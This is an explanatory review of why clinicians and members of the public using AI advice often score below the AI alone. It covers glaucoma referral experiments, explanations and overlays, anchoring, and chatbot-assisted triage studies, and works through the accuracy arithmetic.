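# Keeping humans in the loop in clinical AI: why AI-assisted users often fail to reach the accuracy of the AI alone

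## What is compared: clinician alone, AI alone, and both together

Clinical AI systems use information about a patient to propose a decision, such as a diagnosis or how soon a specialist should see the patient. According to the BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have run many experiments on this arrangement, and they commonly find that people with an AI's help do better than people without it, but worse than the same AI alone.

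Glaucoma can cause vision loss before the patient notices symptoms, and optometrists have to decide which patients need to see a specialist urgently. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a model that makes this decision from routine eye-care data and tested it with 87 optometrists. The optometrists got 51% of the decisions right on their own and 60% with the model's advice. The model alone got 80% right, 20 points more than the optometrists did with its advice.

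Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language, have produced similar results. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 improved modestly but still scored below frontier LLMs working alone.

Many of these experiments concern triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. The chosen course of action, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance, is called the disposition. Other experiments concern referral, in which a first-contact clinician sends a patient to a specialist and states how urgent the case is. Experimenters often use a vignette, a written patient case, instead of a real patient. They mark answers against a reference standard, the answer counted as correct, which might be a panel's consensus or what later happened to the patient.

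A complete experiment has three conditions: people decide alone, the AI decides alone, and people decide with the AI's help. In the second condition, the AI's answer is scored directly, which gives its standalone accuracy, although someone still has to describe the case to a chatbot (an LLM used through conversation). The third condition gives the team accuracy. The performance gap is standalone accuracy minus team accuracy on the same cases, and it was 20 points for the optometrists. If the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, researchers call the result complementarity.

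Experiments also differ in when people see the AI's advice. In some, participants give an initial answer, then see the advice and can revise, so the experimenters can see whose answers change. In others, participants see the case and the advice together. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the second design, because in many workplaces people don't make a separate decision without the AI, and because people tend to anchor on an answer they have already given.

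### Helping the person and improving on the AI

People often confuse whether the AI helps the person with whether the person improves on the AI. The AI helps if the team is more accurate than the unaided person, and the person improves on the AI if the team is more accurate than the AI alone. The optometrists were more accurate with the model than without it, but they did not outperform the model alone.

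In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a team that beats the human alone, and "human-AI synergy", also called complementarity, for a team that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Pooling 106 experiments, they found augmentation on average but not synergy. They observe that many studies look only at augmentation, which makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams assume that the team beats either member, since otherwise they would just use the better one.

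A hospital that already runs an assisted workflow can't easily tell which situation it is in. As Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, it records only the joint decisions. To learn what the clinician or the AI would have done alone, it has to pay for someone to run the case again. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support. The data covered six settings and 8,723 readings. In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted clinicians but lower than the model alone.

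The measure there was a Brier reward, which differs slightly from accuracy. The reader states a probability *p* that the condition is present, and the reward is 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, so confident mistakes reduce the reward the most. In the melanoma study, clinicians with basic AI support scored 0.084 higher than clinicians alone and 0.021 lower than the model alone. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, so an earlier look may have influenced a later one.

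Even when AI help makes people much more accurate, they may do better or worse than the AI alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people using it. People and AI together can also outperform the AI alone, at least outside medicine. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%.

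### Where a team's accuracy comes from

Some simple accounting separates what users gain from an AI's advice from what they throw away. Take a set of cases that each have one correct answer, and let:

- *a* be the AI's standalone accuracy
- *r* be the share of its right advice that users follow
- *c* be the share of its wrong-advice cases that users still get right

A user can finish with the correct answer by following right advice, or by getting the case right in spite of wrong advice. Therefore:

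team accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Schoeffer and colleagues give the same identity for decisions with two options, as correct adherence plus correct overrides. Subtracting *a* from both sides shows that the team beats the AI only if:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

The left side represents the AI errors that users correct, and the right side represents the good advice that they reject. A user who followed every recommendation would have *r* = 1 and *c* = 0, and would score exactly *a*. So wherever there is a performance gap, users lost more accuracy than they gained by departing from the advice.

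Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and users follow its correct advice 90% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the AI gets 80 right, and users get 8 of those wrong by rejecting its advice. To be more accurate than the AI alone, they must correct more than 8 of its 20 errors, or 40%. Now suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases and users follow its correct advice 95% of the time. Out of 2,000 cases, the AI gets 1,900 right, and users get 95 of those wrong. They must then correct more than 95 of its 100 errors.

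For a given *r*, users must correct a larger share of the AI's errors to outperform a more accurate AI, because it gives them fewer errors to correct and more right advice that they could wrongly reject. Their rescue rate must exceed (1 − *r*) multiplied by *a* / (1 − *a*). The multiplier *a* / (1 − *a*) is 4 at 80% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

| AI accuracy | Users follow 90% of right advice | Users follow 95% | Users follow 99% |
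|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | impossible | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | impossible | impossible | 99% |

Each cell gives the share of the AI's errors that users must exceed in their corrections to beat the AI alone. "Impossible" means that correcting every error would still not make up for the correct advice users rejected. Schoeffer and colleagues describe the same constraint using the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that a person follows. In a two-option task, a person must follow more than 40% of them to have any chance of beating an AI that is 70% accurate, and more than 80% if the AI is 90% accurate.

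A more accurate AI can improve its users' accuracy and still widen the gap between them and the AI. Users with *r* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.40 exactly match an AI that is 80% accurate. If the same users, with the same habits, work with an AI that is 95% accurate, their accuracy rises to 87.5%, but they trail the AI by 7.5 points. In practice, their habits probably change too. Dunning and colleagues (2024), cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, found that people tend to over-rely on highly skilled AI and under-rely on less skilled AI.

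The identity also limits what could have happened in a published experiment. If the glaucoma model was right on 80% of the cases that the optometrists saw, a team accuracy of 60% means that they followed at most 75% of its right advice. That maximum assumes they corrected none of its errors, and each correction would lower it. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified images of birds with an AI that was 73% accurate. People alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, so the team must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In another task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

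Kong and colleagues prove, for a mathematical model of a two-option decision, that a user who correctly weighed their own evidence and the AI's advice would be at least as accurate as either alone. Any shortfall in the model therefore comes from how people use the advice. The proof assumes that the AI's message conveys all of its relevant evidence, which a one-line recommendation may not do.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

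Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI's advice when it is right, and its rate is 1 − *r*. Over-reliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, which lowers *c*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, describes the ideal as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

How often a person follows an AI's advice is a poor guide to how well they can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 two-option decisions and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the person could get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the decisions right, depending on which 7 recommendations they follow. Choosing the 7 at random would give an average of 58%. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong will never beat a better-than-chance AI on average,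 however often they follow it.

Automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a purported AI gave them incorrect suggestions. The lower figures measure *c* directly because they come from cases where the advice was wrong. More experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, but by less.

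Where a case has more than two possible answers, *c* can be low even without over-reliance, because a user who spots the AI's error must also know the right answer. A nurse might rightly reject an AI's advice of self-care, choose a routine appointment, and still be wrong because the patient needed an ambulance. The nurse did not over-rely on the AI, but the case still counts against *c*. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) includes a thought experiment in which two people sort images into 1,000 classes. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is correct, and both reject it when it isn't, yet one would be right 82% of the time and the other 55%.

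### In the loop and on the loop

This arithmetic assumes a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews each AI output before it takes effect. In medicine, that person is usually the individual clinician, who has to consider every recommendation, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) explains. With a human on the loop, the AI acts and a person monitors, audits and can intervene. The European Commission's page on its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists both as ways to provide oversight. According to the health-data company Healthmonix, Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego, distinguishes them by whether the clinician verifies the AI's suggestion before acting or reviews what the AI has already done within set bounds.

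When the monitor in an on-the-loop system does not step in, the system is as accurate as the AI alone. The AI-alone condition therefore matters in practice even where nobody proposes to remove people altogether.

Humans can also be in the loop away from the patient. The American Medical Informatics Association's proposed policies separate the clinical loop, where clinicians accept, modify or override an output, from a governance loop for approving systems and a learning loop for monitoring and updating them. Experiments on team accuracy measure only the clinical loop. A clinician missing an AI's error in one patient is little evidence that an auditor with thousands of records would also miss a failing system.

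### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy score counts all triage errors equally, whether they rate a case as less urgent than the reference standard does (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). Wong and Wong (2026) explain in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* that under-triage can delay care for high-risk patients, while over-triage can worsen crowding by giving patients priority they don't need.

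Two systems with similar accuracy can therefore carry different risks, which depend on how serious each error is as well as on the split between under-triage and over-triage. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, published in November 2026, ChatGPT was right on 80% of cases, over-triaged 15% and under-triaged 5%. OpenEvidence was right on 70%, over-triaged 20% and under-triaged 10%. But both recognised every case in the most urgent category. In the cases they under-triaged, they failed to recommend a planned follow-up within 24 hours, which is a much smaller mistake than sending home a patient who needs emergency care.

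Some researchers report dangerous errors separately for this reason. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent for triage in remote patient monitoring that detected 97.5% of emergencies, while a panel of six clinicians detected 60.0%. The agent's over-triage rate was 18.9%, lower than the rates of two of the clinicians.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Six LLMs averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (October 2026), where 25 of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency evaluation. Sending every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that set without under-triaging anyone, but it would score close to zero in a family doctor's waiting room, where few patients are emergencies.

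The performance gap has the same limitations. For example, an AI might rate 80 of 100 patients correctly, over-triage 18 and under-triage 2. A nurse reviewing its output corrects both under-triaged ratings and leaves the other errors alone, but also moves 8 correctly rated patients up to more urgent care than they need. Team accuracy is 74%, six points lower than the AI's. But the nurse has also eliminated under-triage while adding eight unnecessary urgent visits, and most people would think that worthwhile if either under-triaged patient was having a heart attack.

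## Glaucoma referrals: optometrists advised by a model that is right 80% of the time

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Johns Hopkins University, tested whether explaining an AI's advice would help optometrists decide when to follow it. They recorded how often the optometrists chose the right referral and how often they accepted wrong advice, which gives an unusually clear view of where a human-AI team loses accuracy. Their preprint, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, describes the design and results in detail.

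Each of the 87 optometrists judged 20 online vignettes of real patients. Each vignette included the patient's age, eye pressure, eyesight and eye medications, and the results of two tests. A visual field test maps what the patient can see across their field of view. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans the back of the eye and measures the layer of nerve fibres that glaucoma thins. The optometrist then chose to refer the patient to a glaucoma specialist within 3 months, to refer them within 3 to 12 months, or not to refer them for now.

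The correct answer depended on whether and when the patient later had glaucoma surgery. It was a referral within 3 months if surgery followed within 3 months of the visit, and no referral if the patient had no surgery within a year.

The optometrists worked through four sets of five cases. They had no AI for the first set. For the other three, in random order, they saw the AI's advice alone, the advice with its three most important features, or the advice with a scorecard. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI was right on four of the five in each set.

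### How each explanation worked

Two different models lay behind the advice. One was a deep-learning model that estimated the probability of surgery from the test results, eye pressure, eyesight and demographic details. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based identification of eyes at risk for glaucoma surgery*, describe an earlier version, which they developed with records of 4,898 eyes. Nobody can read such a model's reasoning directly, so the researchers explained it afterwards with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the features that went into it:

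predicted probability = base value + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

The base value is the model's average prediction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prediction for one eye started from a base of 0.4 and ended at 0.63, just over the 0.6 cut-off for predicting surgery. The prediction for another eye started from the same base and ended at 0.09.

The optometrists saw much less than this. The screen listed the three features that mattered most for that patient, such as a thin nerve fibre layer, but did not show how much each one contributed. The optometrists therefore could not tell a borderline prediction from a confident one, or see which features counted against the prediction.

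The scorecard was a separate, simpler model, a logistic regression converted into points. It starts at 470 and adds or subtracts points for each measurement. A total below 395 means a referral within 3 months, 395 to 500 means a referral within 3 to 12 months, and anything higher means no referral. In Gomez and colleagues' example, the patient loses 9, 55, 19, 28 and 17 points and ends at 342, which means an urgent referral. The scorecard's explanation is the model itself, and an optometrist could check the sum by hand.

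To keep the quality of the advice the same, the researchers used only cases on which both models made the same recommendation.

### More accurate with the AI, but worse than it in both directions

The table gives the published results, except for the row marked as calculated. Gomez and colleagues call over-triage "over-claims" and under-triage "under-claims". They measured each as a share of the cases in which that error was possible.

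| | No AI | Advice only | Advice and top three features | Advice and scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Followed right advice (calculated) | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Over-triage | 49% | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Under-triage | 27% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Median time per case | 35 s | 28 s | 33 s | 33 s |

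All three kinds of support made the optometrists significantly more accurate than they were without AI. The differences between the three could be due to chance. Only the scorecard significantly reduced over-triage, and no kind of support significantly reduced under-triage. Advice alone saved about seven seconds a case, but this mostly disappeared when there was an explanation to read.

The optometrists nevertheless liked the explanations. More than half preferred the scorecard, 31% preferred the list of features, and only 2% preferred advice without an explanation. They rated the scorecard as more helpful than advice alone, but they did not trust the AI's recommendations more when they had it.

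Even with the AI's help, the optometrists made about twice as many over-triage errors and twice as many under-triage errors as the AI alone. Their extra mistakes were therefore not just unnecessary referrals, which might have made them safer than the AI despite their lower accuracy. Going by the mix of cases, the AI alone over-triaged 3 of the 15 patients it could have over-triaged (20%) and under-triaged 1 of the 9 it could have under-triaged (11%).

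Their unaided accuracy was also low for this set of cases. Eleven of the 20 patients had no surgery within the year, so an optometrist who never referred anyone would have scored 55%.

### The gap came from rejected good advice

The published averages are enough to work out how often the optometrists followed right advice. The AI was right in 80% of cases, so:

agreement = 0.8 × *r* + 0.2 × (share of wrong advice accepted)

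For advice without an explanation, this gives *r* = (0.72 − 0.2 × 0.77) / 0.8, or about 71%. The same calculation gives 75% with the top three features and 78% with the scorecard. Everyone saw the same mix of four right recommendations and one wrong one, so combining the averages this way introduces only rounding error.

Following the AI's correct advice at those rates would by itself give accuracies of about 57%, 60% and 62%. The optometrists scored 58%, 60% and 62%, so correcting the AI's errors added about one percentage point at most.

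A second measure supports this. Gomez and colleagues recorded how far each answer was from the AI's advice, counting one step for a neighbouring category and two for the opposite end of the scale. Every AI error in the experiment was two steps wrong, either recommending an urgent referral for someone who had no surgery or no referral for someone who needed surgery within 3 months. Correcting the AI therefore meant giving an answer two steps from its advice. With advice alone, the average distance was 0.33 and 28% of answers differed from the advice, so about 5% of answers must have been two steps away. The figure was about 2% with the features and 1% with the scorecard. These percentages are upper limits on how often the optometrists corrected the AI.

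When the model gave no explanation, optometrists rejected its wrong advice 23% of the time. This helped them little, because an optometrist who changed an urgent referral to one within 3 to 12 months was still wrong.

Under-reliance accounts for essentially the whole performance gap. Rejecting correct advice lowered the optometrists' accuracy by about 23, 20 and 18 percentage points in the three conditions, and they trailed the AI by 22, 20 and 18 points. If they had corrected every AI error and changed nothing else, they would have scored about 77%, 80% and 82%, so only the scorecard group would have clearly beaten the AI. Explanations increased over-reliance, which is important for safety, but over-reliance doesn't put a team behind its AI, since users who accept all the advice match the AI's accuracy.

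### Why the explanations did not help users tell good advice from bad

In all three conditions, the optometrists accepted wrong advice at least as often as right advice. Explanations seem to have made them more willing to agree in general. The clearest increase was for wrong advice, which about 67 of the 87 optometrists accepted without an explanation and about 80 accepted when they saw the top three features. With the scorecard, about 74 accepted it, which was not significantly different from either figure.

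The cases the AI got wrong were probably hard for anyone. Both models had failed on them, which suggests that the measurements were misleading. In three of the four, the AI recommended an urgent referral for a patient who did not have surgery in the following year. If such an eye had a badly damaged visual field and a thin nerve fibre layer, the explanation would have listed those features, and the optometrist could have confirmed on the same screen that they were accurate, even though the advice was wrong.

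Gomez and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a knowledge imbalance. The model has learned from a specialist centre's records, while the optometrist has clinical experience and knows the context of the patient's care. They hoped that explanations would let optometrists check the model's predictions against that experience, but concluded that the explanations made it less clear when to trust the AI.

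The check would be difficult because an optometrist knows that a thin nerve fibre layer is a bad sign, but may not know how thin it has to be before a specialist operates. The optometrist also knows about things that the explanation leaves out, such as the patient's peak eye pressure and target pressure, which participants said a referral should take into account. A list of the model's top three features does not show how much those missing facts would have changed the answer.

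Other experiments have found the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations led participants to follow right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants were 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer and 48.8% accurate after also seeing its explanation, although they became more confident. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment on acute respiratory failure in which a deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help them notice the bias.

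Expertise may offer some protection. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave people a skin-image classifier with one of four kinds of support: the prediction and its confidence, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. Among 623 members of the public, written explanations raised accuracy the most when the classifier was right (by 13.4 points) and lowered it the most when the classifier was wrong (by 21.1 points). The prediction without an explanation raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

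Wrong predictions had little effect on the 153 primary care physicians in a second experiment. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of resilience, but the physicians' task was much harder. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same cases is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

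Explanations may work better when they bring in evidence that the user didn't already have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses Llama-4 Scout to answer dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians, nearly all of them past residency, first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and judged whether its citations supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations helped indicate whether an answer was correct, since the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians found at least one citation supportive, and on 65.8% of the others.

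But physicians often switched to a wrong answer when they found a citation for it convincing. Among those who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when no citation seemed to support the system, compared with only 8 of 23 when one did. Physicians who started with a wrong answer also accepted right advice more often when they found a citation convincing (77%, compared with 34% when they did not). The citations were not assigned at random, so some of these differences may come from the questions. An answer with a plausible source may be a reasonable alternative, or the physician may have been unsure to begin with.

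### Anchoring, and how to measure it

The optometrists' answers were closer to the AI's when its advice came with an explanation. The average distance from the advice was 0.33 steps without an explanation, 0.24 with the features and 0.22 with the scorecard. Anchoring could explain this: people who see a number or an answer first tend to stay close to it, even when they try to adjust.

However, the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from ordinary agreement. The optometrists saw each case and the AI's advice together, so nobody knows what they would have answered without the advice. An optometrist who agreed with the AI might have been anchored by it, been persuaded by it, or reached the same view independently. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting an initial answer before showing the advice.

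Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did collect one. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and then to estimate it again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The second estimate fitted a weighted average:

aided estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

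The experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own. When they had only ten seconds, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's number.

The estimates became more accurate on average, but the decisions that depended on them did not improve. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Across 560 estimates, the AI's advice led the experts to correct a wrong judgement about whether a sample met that threshold 29 times and to abandon a correct one 38 times.

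Some of the 0.44 may not be due to anchoring. An expert's two assessments of the same image will differ a little anyway, and if the AI is reasonably accurate, the second could be closer to its prediction by chance or because the expert took more care. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the movement to subtract.

Evidence is mixed on whether making experts commit to an answer before they see advice keeps them from being anchored by it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's advice, and final accuracy was about the same either way. But seeing the advice first seemed to make more people defer completely, meaning that they were right only when the AI was. Among physicians who read written explanations, that share rose by 19 percentage points.

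### When extra detail leads users away from right advice

Optometrists in an earlier experiment reacted to extra information in almost the opposite way. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) asked 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to diagnose retinal disease in 30 cases (*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*). The optometrists diagnosed ten cases without AI, ten with the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis, and ten with both the probabilities and coloured overlays marking the abnormalities the AI had detected on the OCT scan. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided between diagnoses.

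The optometrists matched the reference standard in 81% of cases without AI, 75% when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw the overlays. The AI's diagnosis was right in 70% of the cases where they saw it. The optometrists were less accurate with either form of AI help than without it, but they did worse than the AI only when they also saw the overlays.

The counts show where the accuracy went:

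| | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis and overlays |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right (*r*) | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| Right when the AI was wrong (*c*) | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Team accuracy | 75% | 68% |

The overlays led optometrists to reject correct diagnoses from the AI. In one case, the AI correctly gave a diagnosis of "normal", but the overlay coloured in a trace of membrane on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane disorder. In another, the overlay marked small pockets of apparent fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed wet macular degeneration instead of the dry form that both the AI and the reference standard gave. The optometrists reported trusting the AI more when they saw the overlays, even though they agreed with its correct diagnoses less often.

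Human graders had trained the overlay algorithm to mark every trace of an abnormality, including traces that a clinician would ignore. The optometrists could see these marks, but the overlays didn't show which traces had been judged harmless. The overlays therefore made the AI's conclusion look weaker, whereas the glaucoma explanations made it look stronger. Neither gave users a reliable way to recognise the AI's errors.

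The size of the effect is uncertain because each format used the same ten cases for everyone. The researchers matched the three sets for diagnosis and difficulty, but the cases with overlays may still have been harder. The reference standard is also debatable for some of these cases. Carmichael and colleagues accept that a specialist could reasonably have diagnosed the membrane.

### How much the 80% figure can bear

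In the glaucoma experiment, the unaided cases always came first, so practice could explain part of the improvement from 51% to about 60%. Fatigue could also have reduced the improvement, since the Moorfields optometrists were less accurate on their third set of cases than on their first. Each condition contained only one wrong recommendation, so the over-reliance figures are based on a single decision per person, and Gomez and colleagues urge caution about them.

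The reference standard is also a problem, because it is based on surgery. Wang and colleagues point out that whether a patient has surgery depends on the surgeon's preferences and the patient's willingness as well as on the disease. An optometrist also has good reasons to refer some patients who will never need an operation, such as an uncertain diagnosis or a treatment that isn't working. If a patient had surgery eight months after the visit, the scoring counts a referral within 3 months as over-triage, though many patients would want to see the specialist well before the operation. The scoring favoured the AI because the models were trained to predict surgery, while the optometrists were asked about referral. The optometrists may therefore have been right to reject some of the advice that was scored as correct.

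The AI was also much better in the experiment than it would be in a clinic, particularly at finding the patients who would need surgery. On a separate test set, the deep-learning model was right 77% of the time and the scorecard 71%. Judging by the published accuracy and detection rates, about three-quarters of the test patients seem to have had no surgery within the year, so never referring anyone would have been right about 75% of the time.

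| Share of patients correctly identified | Experiment's 20 cases | Deep-learning model, test set | Scorecard, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery within 3 months | 4 of 5 (80%) | 35% | 69% |
| Surgery within 3 to 12 months | 4 of 4 (100%) | 23% | 25% |
| No surgery within a year | 8 of 11 (73%) | 92% | 76% |

In the experiment, an optometrist who accepted every recommendation would have matched the model's accuracy but missed one urgent patient in five. An optometrist who did the same with the deep-learning model in an ordinary clinic would misjudge about two-thirds of the urgent patients. Roughly one in nine patients that model recommended not referring had surgery within the year. The scorecard is less accurate overall but finds twice as many urgent cases. A clinic that cared most about preventing blindness would probably choose it, and would still want its optometrists to question a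 recommendation of no referral.

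## Members of the public using chatbots to decide where to seek care

The glaucoma model was given each patient's measurements, but a chatbot has only what the user types, so a person with no medical training must work out which symptoms to mention. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

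In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people choose where to seek care when they use a chatbot. They recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each participant read one or two of ten vignettes and imagined having the symptoms at home. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses.

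### How the researchers scored the answers

Participants first chose one of five dispositions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each vignette until they all agreed on the best option, and only that option counted as correct. Someone guessing at random would score 20%.

Participants also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had each listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. An answer was correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list. Wrong conditions were not penalised, so this score favours anyone who lists many. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average.

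To measure standalone accuracy, the researchers gave each model the full text of a vignette and asked it the same questions, 60 times per vignette.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
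| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the models did much worse on conditions and somewhat worse on dispositions.

The control group chose the right disposition about as often as the chatbot users did, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, so the control group's figure was at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

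The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, as warning that "asking a large language model about their symptoms can be dangerous", but the trial supports a weaker claim. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were, which is more dangerous than overestimating. The chatbots did not correct this, but there is no sign that they made it worse. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group did, though the difference could be chance.

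### Where the right condition disappeared

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones vignette told Command R+ about the pain without giving its location, severity or frequency, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

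Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, and so got narrow answers. One user held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user provided more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the user was in the UK.

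In one example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which doctors treat as the main warning sign of this kind of bleed. The messages therefore differed in an important way, although Bean and colleagues present them as very similar and the advice as an extreme case of inconsistency. The advice to lie down was still unsafe, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can also mean meningitis. A doctor who heard the first description would have asked when the headache started.

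When a model mentioned a relevant condition, it usually mentioned irrelevant ones too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users therefore picked out the right conditions only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Two users seem to have judged the advice by how human it sounded, and one of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

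### How much each cause accounts for

The models' answers included a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases when the models were given the full text, and in about 69 when they talked to a user. Users named one in fewer than 35. So a relevant condition was lost in about 26 cases before or during the model's replies, and in at least 34 afterwards. The second figure is a minimum because some users will have thought of a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

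Missing information probably explains much of the 26-point drop. The researchers read 30 users' conversations, and nine of those users never filled in their incomplete first message. That 30% share is similar to the drop, though 30 conversations are too few for a firm estimate. Part of the drop may also come from a difference in the questions. The researchers asked the models to name relevant conditions, but a user who only asks whether to take a painkiller may get a sensible reply that names none.

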